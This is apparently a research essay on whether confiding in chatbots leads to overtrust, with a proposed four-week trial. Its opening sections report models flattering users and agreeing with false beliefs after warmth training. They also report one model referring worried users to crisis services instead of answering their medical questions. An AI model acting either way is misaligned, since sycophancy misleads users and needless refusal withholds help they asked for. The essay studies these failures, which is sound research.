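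The original models gave wrong answers to between 4 and 35% of questions, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average and by 8.6 points on medical questions. When users expressed sadness, the warm models had an error rate 11.9 points higher than the originals. When users stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points.

Expressing closeness to the chatbot, however, did not significantly widen the gap, and expressing admiration or deference narrowed it to 5.2 points. This is some evidence that the models responded more to distress than to a relationship. But each message contained only one added sentence, which is very different from a month of confiding.

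To check whether the training process itself had caused the damage, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. Those models did about as well as the originals, or better.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three small models from 2024 and 2025 on 15,870 conversations from the same source, once with warm replies and once with the original replies. The models trained on the original replies got worse by at least as much as those trained on the warm ones. On trivia questions, for instance, one DeepSeek model lost 14 points with the original replies and 5 with the warm ones. They conclude that the main problem was training on conversations that differed from the test questions.

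The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Shi and colleagues used models with about 8 billion parameters and nearly ten times as many conversations, so general damage from the training may have hidden a smaller effect of warmth. Their result weakens the claim that warmth itself makes models inaccurate. But they did not train a cold version, so their result can't explain why the cold models in the earlier study kept their accuracy when the warm ones did not.

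Shi and colleagues also tested emotional messages on two of the models, before and after further training. When the user sounded sad, angry, happy or desperate, the models became more honest and slightly less sycophantic, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier result on sadness. But five of the six versions got worse at medical reasoning. Without further training, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 43% to 29% correct, partly because it sometimes referred people to crisis services instead of answering their medical question. A frightened user who describes a symptom could therefore get a worse answer than a calm one, even if the model isn't flattering them.

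All of these results may soon be out of date. The newest model in the tests of history and memory, GPT-5.6 Sol, is no longer current, and none of the studies included today's leading models. GPT-5.1's resistance to the students' profiles shows that more agreement isn't inevitable. But a good score on one test doesn't guarantee a good score on another, as GPT-5.2's poor results with Mem0 show.

### Four combinations of trust and reliability

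Suppose that at the start of the month the injured woman expects 70 good answers in 100 on some kind of question and gets 70, so her trust is well calibrated. Over the month, her trust either rises to 85 or stays at 70, and the assistant's reliability either rises to 80 or falls to 60. These figures are invented.

| | Reliability rises to 80 | Reliability falls to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rises to 85 | 5 points too high | 25 points too high |
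| Trust stays at 70 | 10 points too low | 10 points too high |

The worst case, and the one people usually worry about, is that a user's trust rises as the assistant's reliability falls. But she can also come to overtrust the assistant if its reliability falls while her trust stays the same. She would have little reason to notice the fall, since people in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues found a chatbot with a memory no more helpful than one without. If trust and reliability both rise, her extra trust is mostly deserved.

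Her initial trust also matters. The quiz experiments suggest that many people trust a chatbot highly from the first conversation. If she had begun by expecting 90 good answers when the assistant gave 70, she would have overtrusted it by 20 points before telling it anything. Giving it useful details could then halve that gap by raising its reliability to 80 while her trust stayed the same.

She may also be in different cells of the table for different questions. The assistant's advice on when to go back to work has probably improved. It may have stored her side of the argument and become less reliable on whether she was unfair to her husband. Most of what she has confided should make no difference to its answer about the deadline for filing a claim.

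## Study designs that could detect overtrust

To detect overtrust, researchers have to compare how often people think an assistant's advice is right with how often it actually is, and repeat the comparison as people confide more. Nobody has done this for advice about people's own lives. The four-week trial proposed below would combine the random assignment and daily conversations of the longer trials with the right-or-wrong questions of the quiz experiments.

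### What the usual measures miss

A trust questionnaire can measure trust well without measuring calibration. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent use of AI, describes a three-question trust scale whose scores changed when researchers varied how trustworthy a system was. The scores also predicted whether people intended to rely on the system. According to the review, though, a high or low score alone can't establish good judgment. For example, a score of six out of seven is appropriate for an excellent assistant but too high for a poor one.

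People may also voice doubts that don't affect their behaviour. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments without feedback, people noticed that an adviser who was always wrong made more errors than one who was always right (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale). They still adopted its answer just as often in the last conversation. They would have seemed warier on a questionnaire alone, so researchers need to measure behaviour as well as belief.

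Satisfaction scores are a poor measure of overtrust because people can enjoy a chatbot's company without getting good advice. The scores also change over time. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, the relationship-seeking chatbots lost most of their lead in engagement, so a single-session test would have measured the difference at its largest. Such a test also couldn't have shown whether a month of conversation made anyone easier to mislead.

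Counting how often people follow advice comes closer to measuring overtrust, but it can make greater overtrust look like an improvement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI was right 75% of the time. With one interface, people followed 67.8% of the correct advice and rejected 43.8% of the incorrect advice. With a richer one, they followed 77.4% and rejected 35.4%. The share of appropriate decisions rose from about 62% to 67%, even though people were worse at rejecting bad advice, because they followed more advice of both kinds and most of it was correct.

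*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes the usual test for appropriate trust, which is to change how trustworthy the system is and see whether reliance changes too. On this view, trust is appropriate when the system's trustworthiness causes it. The proposed trial applies this test question by question by making some advice right and some wrong. It also randomly assigns some participants to confide in the chatbot.

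### A four-week trial

Everyone in the trial would talk to the same assistant for ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers would randomly assign people to one of three groups:

- In the deep group, the assistant asks increasingly intimate questions about the person's life.
- In the shallow group, it asks about everyday tastes and routines.
- In the third group, it discusses films, history and science and doesn't ask about the person at all.

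Contact time has to be equal across groups because people may come to trust an assistant through familiarity alone. The assistant would have the same memory and manner in every group. Its own disclosures could affect trust directly, so it would reveal nothing about itself, unlike the chatbot in the small trial by Lee, Yamashita and colleagues.

The study would randomly assign encouragement to confide, but people would still decide how much to reveal. Some people in the deep group will give guarded answers, and someone discussing a film about divorce may start describing their own divorce. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, comfort with sharing personal information averaged 68 out of 100 across all versions and topics, so the third group may well confide something. Coders who don't know which group each person is in should therefore rate the breadth and depth of what people reveal. The main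 analysis should still compare people by assigned group, since those who choose to confide may be more trusting to begin with.

The groups would also differ in ways other than how much they disclose. Intimate questions may make the assistant seem interested in users even if they answer none of them, and the assistant will reply differently to a confession than to a remark about a film. The trial would therefore estimate the effect of intimate conversation as a whole, which is close to what happens in ordinary use, but it wouldn't isolate the effect of confiding.

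At weeks 0, 2 and 4, all participants would answer 48 new two-option questions with known answers. They would answer each question once before and once after seeing the assistant's advice, as in the judge-adviser experiments. A computer would decide at random whether the advice on each question is right or wrong. At 30 seconds a question, each test would take 24 minutes.

Half of the questions would concern subjects people confide about, such as sleep or exercise. One might ask whether muscle soreness usually peaks on the day of exercise or a day or two later (the correct answer is later). The other half would be impersonal, like the question about the rock and the canoe. None of the answers should depend on facts about the user, so knowing the user better would give the assistant no advantage on either half. If confiding made people accept more advice only on personal subjects, their extra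 trust would be fairly specific. If it also made them accept more advice on the impersonal questions, their trust would have spread to unrelated subjects.

Writing good test questions takes some work. Jones and colleagues first tried theirs on 90 people, whose accuracy ranged from 19% on one question to 88% on another. Yazan and colleagues planned to use questions that language models had previously got wrong, but newer models could answer most of them, so they wrote most of the questions themselves. They also made the right and wrong advice similar in length and structure so that neither would stand out. Even so, one answer went out of date soon after the experiment ended, when the sources changed and no longer listed Suriname as the country with the most forest per person.

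In the proposed trial, the researchers would write all the advice beforehand and show every group the same words. Otherwise, an assistant with more information about a user might give more persuasive advice, and the test couldn't separate the effect of the user's trust from the effect of better arguments. The researchers would also randomize which set of questions each person gets each week, in case one set is easier.

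These tests can't show whether the assistant gives good advice about someone's own life. To find out, researchers would collect practical questions that participants had asked and have the assistant answer each one twice, once with the person's history and once without it. Experts would grade the answers without knowing which was which. Participants would see only the answers written with their history and estimate how many out of ten were right.

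Suppose the injured woman estimates that experts would approve nine of ten answers, and they approve seven of those written with her history and six of those written without it. Confiding has improved the advice she gets, but she still overtrusts it by 20 percentage points. Experts won't always agree on whether someone should settle a claim, so each answer needs at least two graders, and the researchers should report results separately for questions on which the graders disagree.

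### Measuring acceptance of right and wrong advice

Let H be the share of right advice that people accept and F the share of wrong advice that they accept. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, calculate both only from cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Someone who already agreed had nothing to accept. They then use two formulas from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people tell a signal from noise:

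d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. The measure d′ is how well people tell right advice from wrong, and is zero if they accept both equally often. The measure c is their tendency to accept or reject advice whatever its quality, and is negative if they lean towards accepting it.

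In the invented results below, both groups start with the same scores. The group encouraged to confide deeply then accepts much more wrong advice, while the other group's scores change only a little.

| Group | Week | Right advice accepted (H) | Wrong advice accepted (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Deep disclosers | 4 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.92 | −0.71 |
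| Others | 4 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 1.15 | −0.42 |

For week 0, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.40) is −0.253. Their difference, d′, is about 1.09, and c is half their sum with the sign reversed, or −0.29.

Acceptance of wrong advice rose by 20 percentage points among the deep disclosers and by 4 among the others, so confiding accounts for a rise of 16 points. About 12 of those points come from greater readiness to accept advice, and the other 4 come from poorer discrimination between right and wrong advice. If the disclosers had kept their response criterion (c) of −0.71 but discriminated as well as the others, they would have accepted about 56% of the wrong advice.

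A general reminder that the assistant makes mistakes might help people who are too ready to accept everything it says, but people who have become worse at spotting errors would need help with particular answers, such as sources they can check.

But as Berger and colleagues point out, people do better by taking more advice when the AI is more accurate than they are. Suppose everyone in the table receives only advice that contradicts their first answer. If half of the advice is right, the deep disclosers' share of correct decisions falls from 70% to 64% over the month, while the others stay at 70%. If three-quarters of it is right, the deep disclosers improve slightly, from 75% to 76%, and the others reach 77%. In that case, the deep disclosers could do a little better by accepting still more advice.

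So a rise in F alone doesn't prove overtrust. Participants also have some reason to accept wrong advice in the tests, because it seems to come from an assistant that may be right far more than half the time in their daily conversations. Comparing the groups helps because the assistant is equally reliable for everyone on questions where personal history is irrelevant, so better advice can't explain why the disclosers accept more of it. But the disclosers could be less distrustful than the others rather than more overtrusting. To find out, the researchers would also ask participants at each test how many impersonal questions out of ten they expect the assistant to get right in ordinary use, and compare their estimates with its real score.

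The starting figures in the table also imply more acceptance of the AI's answers than many studies have found. Berger and colleagues combined 10 datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When the AI contradicted people, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, which means that people leaned strongly towards keeping their own answer. Most of these systems gave only a prediction or a probability. People seem readier to change their minds when a chatbot argues with them, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

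Researchers who don't want to assume normal curves can use simpler measures. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses "relative AI-reliance", the share of cases in which people who were wrong switch to the AI's right answer, and "relative self-reliance", the share in which people who were right keep their answer when the AI is wrong. With two-option questions, these equal H and 1 − F. They are easier to explain than d′ and c, but they don't separate readiness from discrimination.

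One person's scores will be unreliable under any of these measures. With 24 questions on a subject, someone who is right half the time will disagree with only about six pieces of correct advice and six of incorrect advice. If they accept all six correct pieces, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite. The researchers should therefore fit one statistical model to everyone's answers instead of calculating d′ separately for each person.

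### Checking as an outcome

Overtrust might also show up as less checking. The injured woman could believe her assistant as readily as before but stop looking up what it tells her. The proposed trial could record checking with a browser extension, as Yazan and colleagues did, but only on a few extra questions. If people could look up the answers to the main questions, a habitual checker would accept nearly all the right advice and reject nearly all the wrong advice, whatever they thought of the assistant.

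How often people check a chatbot's answers seems to vary so much from person to person that comparing groups only at week 4 could mislead. If one group happened to include a few more habitual checkers, the difference could look like an effect of confiding, so researchers should compare each person's checking at week 4 with their own at week 0.

Less checking also doesn't necessarily mean more trust. *Verification Without Distrust* reports a survey in which people described checking as a routine; 68% said they always verify factual content, and 36.6% said the same of creative ideas. Someone whose conversations move from facts to feelings might therefore check less without trusting the assistant more. Nor does checking guarantee a better answer. Among Yazan and colleagues' participants, consulting another AI source predicted higher accuracy, but visiting other websites did not.

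Forcing people to choose between two answers can hide that some would prefer not to choose. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found, in an experiment with about 800 people, that AI advice made them about 16 percentage points less likely to suspend judgment. Asking participants to rate their confidence after every answer would help distinguish those who believe the advice from those who are guessing.

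### Which came first

The trial would measure each person's disclosure, closeness and trust three times. Researchers could use these measurements to study which comes first, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest cross-lagged panel models for this kind of question. Such a model estimates whether people who disclose more at one time trust more at the next, after allowing for how much they trusted before. It also estimates whether trust predicts later disclosure.

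*Problematic smartphone use and academic procrastination over an academic year* explains that the traditional version does not separate lasting differences between people from changes within a person. People who are both talkative and trusting could therefore produce an apparent effect even if nobody's trust had changed. A newer version, the random-intercept model, estimates a stable average for each person and analyzes only departures from it.

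That version needs at least three rounds of measurement, which the proposed trial would only just provide. With fewer than four rounds, it can be unstable in small samples. It also can't account for causes that change over time, according to *Questionable prospective effect of perfectionism on depression*. If the woman's back gets worse for a fortnight, she may confide more and rely more on the assistant's advice, without either causing the other.

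In *Spurious effects in random-intercept cross-lagged panel models*, Sorjonen, Nilsonne and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 people with scores on two variables that had no effect on each other. When a shared state, such as a long difficult period, affected both variables and persisted from one measurement to the next, the model showed effects that didn't exist. They then reanalysed real data on self-esteem and problematic eating from 1,856 Dutch teenagers. Depending on which model they used, higher self-esteem seemed to reduce problematic eating, increase it or have no effect.

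Researchers in another study used the random-intercept model to argue that curiosity and creativity reinforce each other. Sorjonen, Melin and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on that claim in *Using triangulation to evaluate findings from random-intercept cross-lagged panel models*. They analysed the same data from 400 people with several other models, and the results contradicted the claim.

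Random assignment avoids most of these problems for the main question, because a bad fortnight is about equally likely in every group. It doesn't show whether confiding affects trust through closeness or through something else. Cross-lagged models could suggest an answer, but researchers should try several and treat agreement between them as a reason for a further experiment. Two-week gaps between tests may also be too long to show which change came first, because if people feel closer to the assistant on Tuesday and trust it more by Thursday, both changes will appear in the same test.

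### How many people, and who leaves

A 16-point difference between two groups would be easy to find. A study would need about 90 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. For a 5-point difference, it would need about 890 in each. This assumes that each person disagrees with six pieces of wrong advice per subject at each test, and that real changes in acceptance vary between people with a standard deviation of 15 points.

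The smaller figure is more realistic to plan for. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking chatbots raised reliance by fewer than three points out of 100, although their scale isn't directly comparable. If the proposed trial also kept about 89% of its participants to the end, as theirs did, it would have to start with about 1,000 people per group, or 3,000 in total. Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 people per group to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, which is about twice the size of a 5-point change in the proposed trial.

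Dropout could distort the results even if every group lost the same number of people. In Akbulut and colleagues' five-day trial, 9.75% dropped out after the first session, with no significant difference between groups. But people can leave one group because they are busy and another because they have caught the assistant in a mistake. If a fifth of the deep group accepted 20% of wrong advice and the rest accepted 50%, the average would be 44%. If that fifth left, the average would rise to 50% even though no one's behavior had changed.

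Comparing each person with their own earlier score removes this error but not all of the bias, because those who left might have become even warier. Someone who quits in the second week because the assistant gave bad advice is one of the most informative people in the trial, so the researchers should keep inviting people to the tests after they stop chatting and pay them for each test separately.

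### Planted errors

The tests could make people suspicious, which would hide the overtrust the trial is meant to detect. The results from Jones and colleagues are fairly reassuring, since people without feedback grew no warier of a bad adviser, so the proposed trial would withhold scores until the end. But those experiments involved only five conversations in one sitting, and three tests with half the advice wrong would give people far more chances to notice errors. To check for this effect, the researchers could randomly excuse half of each group from the week 2 test. If the people who took it accepted less advice at week 4 than those who skipped it, the test would have made them warier.

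Planting errors also means deceiving people. In the consent form, Jones and colleagues told participants that the study required some deception and warned them that the adviser might not always be correct. Afterwards, they explained the deception and gave each participant all the questions with the correct answers. Warning participants could make them accept the adviser's answers less often, but it would do so in every group.

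Debriefing is harder in the proposed trial because four weeks is a long time to leave someone with a false belief. Correcting the errors after each test would solve this, but it would also teach participants how accurate the assistant is. As a compromise, the trial should plant only errors that can do no harm in a month, such as one about a rock and a canoe. It should not include wrong advice about medicines, debts or legal deadlines.

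Whether an error is harmless also depends on the person. Being wrong about when muscle soreness peaks matters little to most people, but it could mislead someone who is deciding whether an exercise has hurt her injured back. The researchers should check the questions against what each participant has disclosed and remove any that touch on a current problem. They would have to remove matching questions for people in the other groups, or the test would be easier or harder for the deep disclosers.

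Harmless questions may not show how people behave when more is at stake. In the experiment on suspending judgment, AI advice lowered people's accuracy by about 18 percentage points, and raising the stakes didn't significantly change this. Advice also made people more confident, but this increase was about 10 points smaller, on a 100-point scale, when the stakes were higher. The accuracy result gives some reason to think that people don't accept wrong advice only because they're careless about trivial questions. But no experiment can ethically put something like a legal settlement at stake, which is another reason to have experts grade the assistant's real answers.

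In their paperclip task, Akbulut and colleagues promised a prize for a perfect list, although they later paid everyone the maximum. Such a promise affects how much risk people should take, whatever the researchers pay later. A small, equal payment for each correct answer would avoid this problem.

The debriefing should correct participants' trust as well as the false advice they were given. Participants who learn that half of the test advice was deliberately wrong may stop believing an assistant that is usually right, so the researchers should tell them how it scored on real questions. A short follow-up a month later could check whether they had become too suspicious.

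Encouraging people to confide in a chatbot may harm them. In a pilot with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues saw the model sometimes escalate the emotional content of a conversation, so they changed its instructions before the main trial. Participants in the proposed trial should be able to skip any question, delete what they have said and leave the deep group without losing pay. Staff should also watch for distress or growing dependence, since the trial might cause the harm it is meant to measure.

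### Cheaper designs

A trial with 3,000 people is expensive, and assistants may change before it ends. Three cheaper designs could each answer part of the question.

| Design | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying real histories | Whether a user's history makes the assistant's answers better or worse | Whether the user's trust changes |
| Simulated users | Which features of a disclosure history change the answers | Anything about human trust, and much of how people really confide |
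| Monitoring logs with consent | What people confide and ask over months of ordinary use | What they privately believe, and usually whether the advice was right |

Replaying donated chat histories to a model is the easiest design to repeat when a new model comes out. With 200 histories and 50 questions with known answers, researchers would need 20,000 answers to compare the model's performance with and without each history, and a computcould grade them. The questions could include some where the history helps, some where it is irrelevant and some where the user has expressed a mistaken opinion. But the histories would come from conversations with an older assistant. People might have told a new one different things, and a better one might have asked about a symptom, such as headaches, that the user never mentioned.

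Researchers have more control over simulated users than over real people, who contradict themselves, drop a subject for a week and mention something important in passing. Kwok and colleagues used a separate model to check whether each message from their fictional users was as intimate as planned. If it wasn't, the model playing the user tried again, up to 12 times. Researchers could also ask a simulated user whether it accepts the assistant's advice, but its answer would be evidence about the language model playing the part, not about people.

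Chat logs record real people, but Kwok and colleagues point out that the depth of disclosure, the topic and the length of the relationship tend to change together in ordinary conversations. Someone who confides more in the third month may also be asking harder questions. Software that looks for signs of trust in the transcripts would also produce false alarms, and people who agree to share their logs may be unusually open.

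Logs would be much more useful if the assistant asked users once or twice a week how likely its last answer was to be right, and experts later graded that answer. If 300 people each answered ten such questions over three months, researchers would have 3,000 pairs of user estimates and expert grades, all about advice the users had wanted. They could then see whether the gap between estimates and grades grew as people disclosed more, and whether it was larger for legal questions than for questions about exercise.

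This design would measure calibration more directly than any of the longer studies so far, and it would need no planted errors. It couldn't show that confiding caused the gap, because the researchers wouldn't assign people to confide. Asking users "How likely is this to be right?" might also make them more careful. To estimate that effect, the researchers could ask some users every week and others only in the last month, then compare their answers.
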